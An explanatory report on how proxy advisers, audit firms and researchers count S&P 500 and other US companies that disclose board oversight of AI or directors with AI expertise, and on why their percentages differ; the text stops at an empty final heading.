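# How many companies disclose board oversight of AI and directors with AI expertise

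## What do these studies count, and who does the counting?

Since 2023, proxy advisers, audit firms and research groups have published counts based on what large US companies disclose about their boards' handling of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the counts cover either companies that say the board or one of its committees oversees AI, or companies that name at least one director with AI expertise. Other studies survey directors and executives on the same subjects. The published percentages can differ widely even for the same companies in the same year, and much of the difference comes from what each organisation chose to count.

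### Boards and the documents that describe them

Shareholders elect a board of directors, usually around ten people at a large company, to supervise the business. The board sets major policies, hires and fires the top executives, approves their pay and oversees how they manage risk, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook Chapter 2*. The executives run the company from day to day. Board oversight of AI therefore means that directors hear reports from management, question them and approve broad limits, but do not normally choose AI systems or run AI projects.

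Boards divide their work among committees, usually an audit committee for the accounts, a nominating committee for choosing director candidates and a compensation committee for pay. Some boards add a risk or technology committee. The New York Stock Exchange requires audit committees to discuss policies on risk assessment and risk management, though it does not make them solely responsible for risk, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2025* (2025). Most companies have assigned AI and cybersecurity to an existing committee, usually the audit committee, the accounting firm EY found in *Seven questions boards should ask after the 2026 proxy season* (2026). The exchange's requirement may help explain why they choose the audit committee.

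Nearly all the counts rest on two public documents. One is the proxy statement (DEF 14A), which goes to shareholders before the annual meeting and describes each director, the committees and how the board works. Many companies include a skills matrix in it, a table showing which directors have which skills. No rule prescribes the matrix, so every company picks its own categories. One may list AI separately, while another has a single "technology" row covering software, cybersecurity and AI, so readers can't tell which directors know about AI.

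The other document is Form 10-K, the annual report that a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. In its risk factors section, the company warns investors about things that could hurt the business. The share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to The Conference Board, a business research organisation. These warnings need not mention the board, so the 83% figure doesn't measure board oversight.

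### What US rules require

Most of the material used in these studies comes from disclosures made under two items of Regulation S-K, the SEC's catalogue of required disclosures. Item 407(h) requires a company to disclose "the extent of the board's role in the risk oversight" of the business, such as how the board administers that function. The current text of Item 407(h) mentions no particular risk (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance*), so a company can comply by describing its risk oversight in general, without mentioning artificial intelligence.

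Item 401, reproduced in Deloitte's *Subpart 229.400 — Management and Certain Security Holders*, requires a company to briefly discuss the experience, qualifications, attributes or skills that led to the conclusion that each director should serve. The SEC adopted this requirement in 2009 over the objections of most of the companies, law firms and bar groups that commented. Some argued that a good board combines complementary skills, so describing each director separately would tell investors little. Others feared that publicising a director's specialised knowledge could increase that director's legal liability. The SEC kept the person-by-person disclosure and made it annual, even for directors not up for election that year. But it dropped a reference to "risk assessment skills" from its draft and let companies decide which skills to describe. A director who once ran a machine-learning team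 may therefore be described as an AI expert in one proxy statement and as an experienced technology executive in another.

US rules require a company to disclose whether its audit committee has at least one "financial expert", name that person, and explain why if it has none. Federal securities law also requires disclosure of the board's role in overseeing cybersecurity risk, as Chambers notes. No equivalent requirement exists for AI, so a proxy statement that doesn't mention AI is hard to interpret, because the board may discuss AI every quarter or may never have raised it.

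The general rules still have some force. In 2022 SEC staff sent about three dozen letters asking companies for fuller disclosure under Item 407(h), according to a law firm memo summarised in *Staff Comments* (2023), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net. In June 2024 the staff stated that existing requirements could also cover information about AI that is material, meaning important to investors. In October 2026 the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was reviewing what AI companies tell investors and that inaccurate statements could lead to action, as reported in EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). A company that makes a false claim about AI therefore takes a legal risk that it could often avoid by saying nothing.

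The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which advises the agency but cannot make rules, tried to get more specific disclosure. PLI's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee to Discuss Recommendations for AI Disclosure* (2025) outlines the committee's draft recommendation, which would have companies define "artificial intelligence", disclose any mechanisms their boards have for overseeing its deployment, and report how they use it. The committee wanted the SEC to fit this guidance into existing items of Regulation S-K, according to *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025), another TheCorporateCounsel.net post. It adopted the recommendation on December 4, 2025, by 14 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025).

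SEC chairman Paul Atkins had rejected the idea before the vote. In *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), speaking for himself and not the Commission, he argued that investors already learn how AI affects a company under the existing principles-based rules, and that the SEC should resist writing prescriptive requirements for every "new thing".

By late 2026 the SEC had not turned the recommendation into a rule, but it had begun to reconsider all of Regulation S-K, leaning toward less disclosure. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) asked the public how to avoid requiring companies to disclose immaterial information, with comments due by April 13. In November 2026 the agency proposed an overhaul of the rules on executive pay. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not list Item 401 or Item 407 among the provisions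 to amend. In a note to clients, *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster advises companies to keep preparing their 2027 proxy statements under the current rules.

A change in terminology could distort the counts even if the rules stay the same. In late November 2026, President Trump announced that the SEC would soon require the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to The Express Tribune's *Trump says US market regulator will require 'super intelligence' label for AI* (2026). He gave no timetable or method of enforcement, and the SEC had not commented. If companies did switch terms, any study that searches filings for the old term would record a false drop in disclosure.

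### Two kinds of study and two kinds of percentage

A disclosure count is a study that reads company filings and reports the share containing a given statement. Anyone can repeat it, since the filings are public, but the result depends on which statements qualify. ISS-Corporate, a firm that sells governance advice and data to companies, published one of the first. Nikitas, in *AI Governance Appears on Corporate Radar*, examined the proxy statements that S&P 500 companies filed from September 2022 through September 2023. A company counted as having oversight of AI if it disclosed any one of these:

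- that the full board or a committee was responsible for AI, or had considered it during the year
- that at least one director had expertise in AI
- that the company had an AI ethics board or similar body, which is often a group of staff from several departments and need not include any directors

The headline figure of just over 15% is a composite measure. Only 1.6% of companies disclosed explicit oversight, meaning a statement that the full board or a named committee oversees AI. Reading the headline figure as the share of boards that had formally taken on AI would overstate that share by a factor of about nine.

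A director survey asks directors or executives about their boards. It can cover things that no filing contains, such as how well directors think they understand AI, but its results depend on the respondents' memory and candour, and on who chose to reply. The Conference Board used both methods in its April 2026 release, which combines data from S&P 500 filings with a survey of 130 executives, largely from US public companies. The filings and the survey cover different groups of companies. Even if the 130 executives were a random sample, a percentage near 50 would have a margin of error of about nine points either way.

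Studies can report AI expertise on boards in two ways. The company-level share is the percentage of companies with at least one director described as having AI expertise, and the director-level share is the percentage of all directors described that way. Suppose ten companies have ten directors each, and five of the hundred directors are described as having AI expertise. The director-level share is 5%. The company-level share is 10% if all five sit on one board, and 50% if they sit on five different boards.

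More generally, with *b* boards of *m* members each and *k* experts in total, the number of boards with an expert can be as low as *k*/*m*, rounded up, and as high as *k* or *b*, whichever is smaller. Dividing by *b* gives the share of companies with an expert. Since experts are rare and companies seldom have several, the real share tends toward the upper end of that range. In EY's figures for the S&P 500 in 2026, for example, 37% of companies cited AI experience for at least one director, but only 5% of directors had such experience cited.

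Both figures, the share of companies and the share of directors, are correct, so a writer can choose the one that shows progress or the one that shows a shortage. Sometimes the two get mixed up. A heading in the Conference Board's release presents technology skills and AI expertise (under 3%) as shares of *companies*, but the text beneath it gives the same numbers as shares of *directors*. The AI figure makes sense only as a share of directors, because ISS-Corporate had already found a director with AI expertise at 13% of S&P 500 companies in 2022–2023 filings.

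### The organisations and their data

Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, the two largest proxy advisers, both study board oversight of AI. Proxy advisers recommend to investors how to vote at annual meetings. ISS belongs to ISS STOXX, a group that also sells investors a governance rating. ISS STOXX's *Governance QualityScore* describes the rating's methodology, which produces scores from 1 to 10 using proxy statements, 10-Ks and other public documents. Companies can ask to check the data held on them. The rating has included questions on AI since late 2025. ISS-Corporate, also part of the group, sells to the companies that the rating covers. The group therefore has something to sell to both investors and companies when AI oversight becomes a standard item of disclosure.

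EY and Deloitte audit and advise many of the companies in these samples. EY publishes its counts through its Center for Board Matters, usually with suggestions for directors; the 2026 report encourages boards to build their "AI acumen" and to communicate it. Deloitte surveys directors and also studies filings. The Investor Advisory Committee based its draft partly on a 2024 report by Deloitte and the USC Marshall School of Business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Corporate AI Risks Unclear Absent SEC Aid, Agency Advisers Say* (2025). The Conference Board is a nonprofit funded partly by corporate memberships, and it offers its members benchmarking data. Most of these organisations therefore have a reason to present a low figure as a gap that companies should close, and perhaps to pay less attention to whether closing it improves anything, though this doesn't make their numbers wrong.

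There are also fewer independent data sources than reports. Much of the published data on US companies comes from ISS or ESGAUGE, a data-mining firm whose clients include companies, asset managers, law firms and auditors. EY credits ESGAUGE for all the data in its 2026 report. The Conference Board's April 2026 release names no supplier, but ESGAUGE is a likely one. It powers the organisation's benchmarking platform, according to ESG Today's *The Conference Board Launches ESG Benchmarking Platform for US Companies*, and its executive director comments on the findings in another Conference Board release on board practices. If EY and The Conference Board both report a rise, they may well be describing the same records.

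Law firms and journalists also repeat these figures. *AI*, a client memo by Gesser, Regner and colleagues from the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, repeats ISS-Corporate's figure that 15% of companies disclose board oversight, but omits the three-part definition behind it. Because the memo relies on ISS-Corporate's count, it doesn't independently confirm the 15%.

### Which companies are in the samples

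The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large listed US companies, and the S&P 100 is a subset of 100 of the largest. The Fortune 100 ranks companies by revenue and includes a few, such as the insurer State Farm, that have no listed shares and don't send out proxy statements. The Russell 3000 includes much smaller companies. A percentage for one of these groups can't be assumed to hold for another. The studies also cover different dates. EY's 2026 figures cover annual meetings through July 29, while The Conference Board's latest figures describe disclosures as of December 2025.

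Several major AI developers are in the S&P 500, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in any of these proxy counts through the 2026 season, since neither had held an annual meeting as a listed company. xAI, the developer of Grok, was also privately held before it became part of SpaceX in early 2026. A developer that goes public must join the relevant index and file a proxy statement before it is counted, so one that listed during 2026 would normally appear in the 2027 counts at the earliest. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, is listed in New York but is exempt from US proxy rules as a foreign issuer. Most companies in the samples are banks, manufacturers, retailers and other businesses that use AI systems built by others.

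## How many companies say their board or a committee oversees AI?

In 2025, about 22% of S&P 500 companies explicitly disclosed that their board or a committee oversees AI. The share was around half among the hundred largest companies and about 6% among listed companies outside the S&P 500. Two years earlier, hardly any companies disclosed this, although the most quoted figure from that time was 15%.

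### The parts of ISS-Corporate's composite measure

The 15% in ISS-Corporate's first report consists mainly of companies that had a director with AI expertise. Nikitas found such a director at 13% of companies (about 65), explicit oversight at 1.6% (about 8) and an AI ethics board at 0.8% (about 4). These shares add up to 15.4%, almost exactly the headline figure, so very few companies can have disclosed more than one of the three. A typical company in the 15% had a director who had, for example, worked for an AI business, but it had disclosed nothing about who on the board dealt with AI.

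The composite measure rose to more than 31% in 2024, according to Rizak and Lomax's *AI in Focus in 2025*. Only about a third of those companies, or 11% of all the companies studied, disclosed explicit oversight. The report also gives the explicit figure as "just under 14%" in a passage about directors, but this is apparently an error. The press release, ISS-Corporate's *Roughly One-Third of Large U.S. Companies Now Disclose Board Oversight of AI* (2025), gives 11% for explicit oversight in 2024 and "just under 14 percent" for companies with an expert director in 2023.

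ISS-Corporate's *Artificial Intelligence and Governance*, published in May 2026, puts board oversight at 22% of the S&P 500 in 2025. It counts directors' skills and company policies separately, so the right comparison is with the 11%, which shows a doubling. Comparing the 22% with the 31% for 2024 would wrongly suggest that oversight fell.

The size of the increase since 2023 is less clear. Frank and Parikh report in *Proxies in Uncharted Waters*, also written for ISS-Corporate, that the share of S&P 500 companies explicitly identifying AI as a matter for board oversight rose from 3.2% in 2023 to more than 20% in 2025. Their 2023 figure is twice Nikitas's 1.6%. The composite figure for 2023 seems to have changed as well. ISS-Corporate says the composite grew by just over 84% from 2023 to 2024, which implies about 17% for 2023 rather than 15%. The later series may include proxy statements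 from the last months of 2023, or the firm may have reread the older ones. The two figures for explicit oversight in 2023 represent only about 8 and 16 companies, but growth over the next two years is fourteenfold from the lower figure and sevenfold from the higher one.

### Counts of the largest companies

EY studies the Fortune 100 companies that have filed both a proxy statement and a 10-K by a cut-off date, which included 79 companies for its 2024 edition and 80 for 2025. The 2025 edition, *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures*, reports that 48% of companies named AI in the proxy statement's discussion of risk oversight, up from 16% a year earlier. The share that assigned AI oversight to at least one committee rose from 11% to 40%, or from about 9 companies to 32. The 48% is the looser measure because a company can qualify by listing AI among many risks that the board oversees.

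EY's *2025 Proxy Season Review* (Smith and Nashed, 2025) reports a similar jump across the wider S&P 500, where the number of companies naming a committee to oversee AI more than tripled in 2025. It doesn't give the actual number.

Glass Lewis's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, by Wenger, reports the highest count: 54% of S&P 100 companies disclosed board-level oversight of AI in their 2025 proxy statements. Of those companies, 63% named a committee and 37% the full board, or about 34% and 20% of the whole S&P 100. The 34% is best compared with EY's 40%, because both figures cover committee oversight at very large companies. The two counts differ by only a few companies.

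### How the share falls with company size

ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) covers the most companies and reports the lowest disclosure rate. It uses Governance QualityScore data from January 2026 on 3,048 companies in the Russell 3000 and the S&P 500, of which 245 (8%) disclosed board-level oversight of AI.

This 8% and ISS-Corporate's 22% probably come from the same data. ISS-Corporate gives separate percentages for the S&P 500 and the Russell 3000. If "Russell 3000" there means the roughly 2,548 companies outside the S&P 500, readers can convert the percentages into numbers of companies and compare them with ISS's totals. Readers can do the same for AI policies and directors' AI skills. *Investors push boards toward stronger AI accountability* (Suljanovic, 2026) quotes ISS-Corporate as finding no AI-skilled director at 69% of S&P 500 and 87% of Russell 3000 companies, so 31% and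 13% have at least one.

| Disclosure | S&P 500 | Other companies | Implied total | ISS's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board oversight of AI | 22% (110) | 6% (153) | 263 | 245 |
| Director with AI skills | 31% (155) | 13% (331) | 486 | 481 |
| AI policy | 24% (120) | 6% (153) | 273 | 275 |

The counts for skills and policies match closely. The oversight count is 18 companies too high, but rounding explains most of the difference, since the lowest shares that still round to 22% and 6% would give 248. Different extraction dates could account for the rest. Reading "Russell 3000" as the entire index fits much worse, since 13% of 3,000 companies is 390, not 481.

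The 22%, the 6% and the 8% are very likely the same finding with different denominators, so the two reports do not confirm each other. The match also suggests that ISS-Corporate changed its source. Its earlier reports relied on proxy statements alone, while the Governance QualityScore also draws on 10-Ks and other public documents. Some of the doubling between 2024 and 2025 may come from ISS-Corporate reading more documents.

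| Sample | Organisation | What qualifies | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 100 | Glass Lewis (Wenger) | Full board or committee | 54% |
| Fortune 100 (80 companies) | EY | Named committee | 40% |
| S&P 500 | ISS-Corporate | Board-level oversight | 22% |
| Russell 3000 outside the S&P 500 | ISS-Corporate | Board-level oversight | 6% |

Different organisations produced these rows, so part of the decline could reflect how strictly each one counted. But the drop from 22% to 6% occurs within one dataset, which is strong evidence that company size matters. If Glass Lewis and ISS-Corporate had counted in the same way, 54 of the roughly 110 S&P 500 companies with disclosed oversight would be in the S&P 100. That would leave about 56 among the other 400, or 14%, and the S&P 500 average would represent neither group well.

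None of these figures covers the 2026 proxy season. EY's review of that season doesn't include the number of companies disclosing AI oversight, and ISS-Corporate's May 2026 report only has data through 2025. EY had apparently not published a 2026 edition of its Fortune 100 study by early December.

### Full board, audit committee or another committee

In the first ISS-Corporate report, some companies assigned AI oversight to an audit committee that was already responsible for cybersecurity. Others chose a technology committee, a public policy committee or whichever committee handled privacy.

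In 2024 the full board became the most common choice for overseeing AI in the S&P 500, according to Rizak and Lomax, who suggest that companies may have come to see AI as more than an extension of cybersecurity. This and Glass Lewis's finding that 63% of disclosing companies named a committee in 2025 can both be true, because ISS-Corporate compares the full board with each kind of committee separately. With 37% of the companies, the full board could still be the most common choice if the other 63% were split among audit, technology and other committees.

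EY has the best data on that division. Audit committees oversaw AI at 21% of the Fortune 100 companies in 2025 and other committees at 25%, with some companies using both. Audit committees received 44% of all committee assignments, and no other type received more than 15%. These percentages are consistent with 39 assignments at 32 companies, 17 of them to audit committees. EY is therefore right to call the audit committee the usual choice, even though more companies gave AI to some other committee.

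Many oversight arrangements don't fit a single category. In its December 2025 proxy statement, Visa gives the full board overall responsibility and assigns the monitoring of AI risks to the audit and risk committee, according to Equilar's *Tracking AI Disclosures Across Corporate America*. A count that sorts companies into "full board" or "committee" could put Visa in either group.

Few boards have a dedicated technology committee, and EY's figures on how quickly these committees are spreading are inconsistent. Smith and Nashed reported that 13% of S&P 500 boards had one in 2025, up from 8% in 2019. A year later, EY reported 17% for 2026 but 15% for 2022, which is already above the earlier figure for 2025. EY must have changed its data or its definition, so the two reports don't show a four-point rise in one year. The newer figures show a rise of two points in four years. Most technology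 committees predate the recent interest in AI, and a company that has one may not have assigned it oversight of AI.

### How much detail companies give

A sentence and a full page count equally in these studies. Three of the S&P 100 companies that Wenger examined show the range. Lockheed Martin's full board keeps primary oversight of AI, and three committees handle parts of it:

- the audit committee looks at AI in finance, accounting and auditing
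- the classified business and security committee assesses AI in classified programs
- the governance committee oversees a sustainability plan that includes training AI developers in ethical principles

Citigroup's Technology Committee reviews AI as one of the trends that may affect strategy, and management informs it about policies on generative AI. Meta's Privacy and Product Compliance Committee oversees AI development and its risks. Meta's proxy statement contained little else about how the board handles AI, apart from replies to shareholder proposals, although most of the company's products use AI.

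Few companies describe how information about AI reaches directors. In EY's 2025 sample of 80 companies, 16% described how management reports to the board on AI, 8% identified an executive who does so, and 9% mentioned how often. For cybersecurity, where companies must disclose the board's role, the figures for the same companies were 100%, 89% and 99%. This difference is probably the clearest sign of what a disclosure requirement changes. Without one, a large company may well name a committee for AI, but it seldom says enough for readers to judge how closely that committee follows the subject.

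Adding AI to a committee's charter, the document that sets out its duties, is a firmer commitment than mentioning it in a proxy statement, because the duty stays in force until the board amends the charter again. EY found, without giving percentages, that technology, governance and other non-audit committees were more likely than audit committees to have AI in their charters. It also found that companies described the work of these non-audit committees more fully, for instance as reviewing the company's approach to responsible AI development. Audit committees may be less likely to have AI in their charters because they can treat it as part of their existing general risk duties, while governance committees need new wording.

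Glass Lewis found an AI policy, or a clear description of one, at 45% of S&P 100 companies, but only 28% disclosed both a policy and board oversight. Nearly half of the companies that disclosed board oversight (26 of 54) disclosed no AI policy.

### Differences between sectors

Sector rankings changed sharply from one ISS-Corporate report to the next. Utilities came last on the composite measure in the first report, at 3%, according to Financial Newswire's *Board oversight of AI still low*. In 2024 they came first on explicit oversight, at 19%. The S&P 500 contains only about 30 utilities, so these figures represent one company and about six. Financial companies had led on explicit oversight in the first report with 4.2%, or about three companies. With so few companies involved, the rankings can change in a single proxy season.

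The ranking of sectors also depends on the measure. Information technology ranked first on the composite, with 38% of companies in the first report and 51% in 2024, mostly because many technology companies have directors with AI backgrounds (30% and 37%, respectively). A sector can therefore rank high on the composite with very little explicit oversight.

Suljanovic reports that in the 2025 data, utilities and information technology companies disclosed board oversight of AI most often, while financials and health care were near the bottom at about 5% each. These rates probably cover the Russell 3000 and not just the S&P 500, since 5% would be very low for large banks and drug makers when the S&P 500 average is 22%. The Russell 3000 includes hundreds of small banks and biotechnology firms, so the low rates in these two sectors may largely be another effect of company size.

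ISS, apparently working from the same data, nevertheless includes financials and health care among the five sectors where it says AI oversight is concentrated. Those two, together with industrials, information technology and consumer discretionary, account for nearly 75% of the 245 disclosing companies. But the five sectors also contain most of the companies in the Russell 3000, so they would supply most of the 245 even if every sector disclosed at the same rate. The figure is therefore weak support for ISS's view that a few sectors are leading the rest of the market.

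### AI as a disclosed risk

Far more companies warn investors about AI than describe who on the board oversees it. The Conference Board found that 83% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a risk in 2025. ISS-Corporate's figure for disclosure of board oversight is 22%.

The risk figures are also uncertain. In October 2025 The Conference Board put the share at 72%, using 10-Ks available by August 15, while the 83% figure covers disclosures as of December. The 11-point difference is about 55 companies, a large increase for a period when most companies file no annual report. A wider search may therefore have contributed, along with new filings. The 2023 starting point of 12% is uncertain too. Nikitas cites the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, which counted more than 100 S&P 500 companies, or over 20%, with AI risk disclosures at about that time, though it included quarterly reports.

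Companies have good reasons to add warnings about AI more quickly than statements about board oversight. Investors may sue if a company leaves a material risk out of its 10-K, and a warning takes little effort and commits nobody to anything. A company can disclose oversight only if its board has assigned the work, or is at least willing to claim that it did. The gap between warnings and oversight is widest in finance and health care. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of S&P 500 companies warning about AI rose from 14 to 63 in financials and from 5 to 47 in health care, yet ISS-Corporate places both sectors near the bottom for board oversight.

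The gap between companies that disclose AI as a risk and those that disclose board oversight of it is smaller under a stricter test for risk disclosure. In EY's Fortune 100 sample, 89% of companies mentioned AI in their risk factors in 2025, up from 69% in 2024, but only 36% gave AI a risk factor of its own, up from 14%. That 36% is close to the 40% that had assigned AI to a committee. Much of the gap between the 83% that disclose a risk and the 22% that disclose oversight may therefore come from counting companies that say little about AI risk.

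## How many companies report a director with AI expertise, and why do the counts disagree?

The two latest counts for the S&P 500 differ widely. Morgan Stanley's *Governance and AI Adoption* (2026), using ISS data from June, reports that 68% of companies have at least one AI-skilled director. EY, using ESGAUGE data on annual meetings through July 29, reports 37%. The share of individual directors with AI skills is 17% in Morgan Stanley's count and 5% in EY's. The Morgan Stanley figures cover only non-executive directors, those who don't also help run the company. Morgan Stanley's web summary, *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026), rounds the 17% up to "around one-fifth".

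| Source | Sample | Unit | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS-Corporate | S&P 500 | Companies | 11% (2022), 13–14% (2023), 20% (2024), 31% (2025) |
| Morgan Stanley, from ISS data | S&P 500 | Companies | 68% (June 2026) |
| Morgan Stanley, from ISS data | S&P 500 | Non-executive directors | 17% (June 2026) |
| EY, from ESGAUGE data | S&P 500 | Companies | 11% (2022), 37% (July 2026) |
| EY, from ESGAUGE data | S&P 500 | Directors | 1% (2022), 5% (July 2026) |
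| The Conference Board | S&P 500 | Directors | 1.5% (2021), 2.7% (2025) |
| EY | Fortune 100 (80 companies in 2025) | Companies that have or seek AI expertise | 26% (2024), 44% (2025) |

The Fortune 100 figure of 44% includes companies that have no director with AI expertise. EY counted a company if a director's biography cited AI (35%) or if the company listed AI among the skills it wants on the board (15%). Those shares add up to 50%, six points more than 44%, so about five companies met both criteria. About seven of the 35 companies behind the 44% were therefore counted only because they listed AI as a skill they want. The share with a director whose biography cited AI rose from 23% to 35%.

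### From directors to companies

EY's 37% and 5% look contradictory but fit together well. S&P 500 boards typically have 10 to 12 members, according to The Conference Board's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025). If a share *p* of all directors have AI expertise and chance alone decides where they sit, a board of *m* members has no expert with probability (1 − *p*)ᵐ. The expected share of companies with at least one is then

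1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

If 5% of directors have AI expertise (*p*) and each board has 11 members (*m*), the formula gives 43% of companies with at least one such director. EY's reported figure is a little lower, at 37%, which means that the experts cluster slightly, with about 1.5 on each board that has any. For 2022, when EY found AI expertise among 1% of directors, the formula gives 10.5% of companies, and EY reported 11%.

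The same formula converts The Conference Board's 2.7% of directors in 2025 to about 26% of companies. ISS-Corporate reported 31% for that year. The ISS and ESGAUGE figures roughly agreed in 2022 (11% each) and were still fairly close in 2025, assuming that The Conference Board's numbers come from ESGAUGE. The large disagreement seems to have appeared only in 2026.

ISS must be counting people whom ESGAUGE leaves out, because the way directors are spread across boards cannot explain the gap. Five percent of roughly 5,500 S&P 500 board seats is about 275 seats. Even if each were on a different board, only 55% of companies would have an expert, and the ISS data show 68%. Timing doesn't explain the gap either, since EY's data are slightly newer. Nor does the restriction to non-executives, which can only lower the ISS share of companies.

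### What makes a director an expert

ISS-Corporate published its criteria with its first two reports. As Nikitas lists them, a director has AI expertise if any one of these applies:

- current or past employment with companies in AI "or relevant industry"
- current or past positions relevant to the AI industry
- board membership with companies in AI or a relevant industry
- certification in AI
- employment titles related to AI

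Neither report defines "relevant industry". Read loosely, the term would cover a former finance chief of a chip maker or a retired banker who sits on a software company's board. ISS-Corporate can't have applied the third criterion literally, because that would make every director of an AI company an expert, and it found an expert at only 30% of information technology companies in the first report. Its analysts must have used judgment that the published criteria don't describe, so another team using the same criteria could easily get a different number.

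The 68% figure uses a shorter definition. ISS tags a director as having an AI skill if company disclosures reflect "prior experience in AI, machine learning or a related topic", as Morgan Stanley quotes it. What counts as a "related topic" isn't public. The rating question that ISS added in October 2025 is how many directors have "artificial intelligence skills", according to Ervine (2025), in *New AI & Vesting Factors in ISS Governance QualityScore*, and ISS STOXX's public methodology doesn't define the term. According to a footnote in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Director Skills for Navigating a Complex Business Environment* (2025), the definitions of all the skills it covers come from internal data collection guidelines.

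ESGAUGE's definition is no clearer. EY counts AI experience "cited in the proxy" without saying what counts as experience, and The Conference Board's releases don't explain what qualifies. Nobody outside the two data firms can check exactly why one finds more than three times as many AI-skilled directors as the other.

ISS also reports higher shares than ESGAUGE for longer-established skills. In the June data, ISS tags 75% of non-executive directors with technology skills and 48% with information security skills. ESGAUGE's figures for independent directors in October 2025 were 44% for technology and 27% for cybersecurity, according to The Conference Board. ISS's shares are 1.7 to 1.8 times as high, so it seems to credit directors with skills more readily in general when it reads proxy statements. For AI, the ratio is 3.4. Timing can't explain the difference, because ISS's technology and security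 figures are eight months newer than ESGAUGE's, and any growth in between would have raised those two ratios and brought them closer to the AI ratio. The extra gap for AI probably comes from how the two firms tag that skill.

The concentration of AI-skilled directors on some boards also suggests a loose definition of AI skills. About 9% of S&P 500 companies, or 45, have six to ten non-executive directors with AI skills, and they account for at least 270 of the 900 AI-skilled seats ISS counted. If the 900 seats were spread at random across boards of ten non-executives, only about two companies would have that many. It seems more likely that these 45 companies combine AI with technology or cybersecurity in one row of the skills matrix, and tick it for most of the board, than that each found six or more directors with a real background in machine learning.

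In the ISS data, 90% of real estate companies have at least one non-executive director with AI skills, compared with 75% of information technology companies. Under ISS-Corporate's older criteria, information technology led by a wide margin, with 37% of companies in 2024. All the directors whom ISS tags with AI skills also have its technology tag, but only 13% of them have been a chief technology officer, compared with 5% of all non-executive directors. The AI tag probably reflects general familiarity with technology at least as often as expertise in AI.

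ISS's own figures are the hardest to reconcile. The 31% for 2025, derived from Suljanovic's article, probably reflects the ratings data ISS extracted in January 2026. By June the share was 68%, an increase of about 185 companies with an AI-skilled director in roughly five months. A real jump in disclosure is possible, because most large companies filed new proxy statements in that period and knew that ISS had begun asking about AI skills. But ESGAUGE covered the same proxy season and found 37%. Either ISS broadened its tagging or Morgan Stanley received a file with a broader tag than the one in the ratings. Until ISS explains the change, the 31% and the 68% are not reliable evidence of a trend.

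The counts also depend on how companies disclose directors' skills. IBM's director Martha Pollack, a computer scientist, was editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, but IBM's 2025 skills matrix has a category for "Innovation and Emerging Technologies" rather than AI. Researchers looking for AI expertise would find it in her biography but not in the matrix. Wenger gives three examples from the S&P 100: Lockheed Martin identified directors with AI expertise in its matrix, Citigroup identified none, and Meta, which builds its own AI models, chose not to disclose directors' skills.

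### Counting with a language model

The index and ratings company MSCI tried to avoid depending on companies' labels. For MSCI's *GPT-4, Write a Blog Post About Director Skills and AI* (2024), its researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 model read the biographies of 24,035 directors at companies in the MSCI ACWI Index, which covers developed and emerging markets, as of March 25, 2024. The model looked for three kinds of expertise:

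| Tier | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Developing and applying AI | Professional experience in machine learning |
| Transferable | A foundation for understanding AI | An advanced degree in mathematics |
| Ancillary | AI's possible risks and consequences | Professional experience in data privacy |

GPT-4 classified 2.4% of directors as having direct AI expertise, and one in five companies had at least one such director. Half the companies had a director with transferable or ancillary expertise. The same biographies can therefore produce a count of 20% of companies or at least 50%, depending on whether a statistician or a privacy lawyer counts as an AI expert. A count that accepts "related topics" may include some of these people.

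MSCI cautioned that no human had verified the full results. In a validation exercise that included keyword searches and a manual review of 254 profiles, GPT-4 was 93% accurate for direct expertise and 84% accurate for each of the other tiers. These rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because if only 2.4% of directors are experts, a program that classifies no one as an expert is right 97.6% of the time. To judge the 2.4% figure, readers would need to know how many of the directors GPT-4 classified as experts really were, and how many experts it missed.

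*Enhancing AI Governance*, a successor study by Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood of the MSCI Institute, used a newer model and stricter rules. It covered 1,120 companies that stayed in the MSCI World Index of developed markets from December 2021 to June 2025. The study used three GPT-5 agents to classify each director from their biographies and took the majority result. Leading an organisation closely related to AI, directing investments in AI or overseeing it as a regulator counted as expertise, but sitting on an AI company's board or having a bachelor's degree did not.

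By these rules, 286 of 14,528 directors (2%) were AI experts, and the share of boards with at least one grew from 15% to 25%. The researchers estimated 97% accuracy from 254 randomly chosen biographies, but a sample that size would contain only about five experts, so the same problem applies. They found no biography for 21% of directors and counted them as non-experts, which probably makes the totals somewhat too low.

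The study then counted the experts who were in a position to use their expertise. To qualify as "integrated", an expert also had to be independent, own enough shares or be subject to a share ownership policy, sit on fewer than four boards, and hold a leadership role or a seat on a committee for audit, pay, governance, nominations or risk. Only 14% of boards had such a director in mid-2025. An AI expert whose only assignment was the technology committee would fail, because that committee isn't on the list. Investors consulted by the MSCI Institute pointed out that European companies less often pay non-executives in shares, so their directors may fail the ownership test for reasons unrelated to AI.

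In 2025, ISS-Corporate found AI skills at 31% of S&P 500 companies, and The Conference Board's figure implies about 26%. Tufford and colleagues, using a fairly demanding definition, found an integrated expert on about 25% of boards at large and mid-sized US companies, so at least that many had an expert of some kind. Since these counts roughly agree despite their different methods, a quarter to a third is probably a fair estimate of the share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed a director with a real AI background in 2025. A rise from that range to EY's 37% in 2026 is plausible, but a rise to 68% is not.

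### New directors or new descriptions

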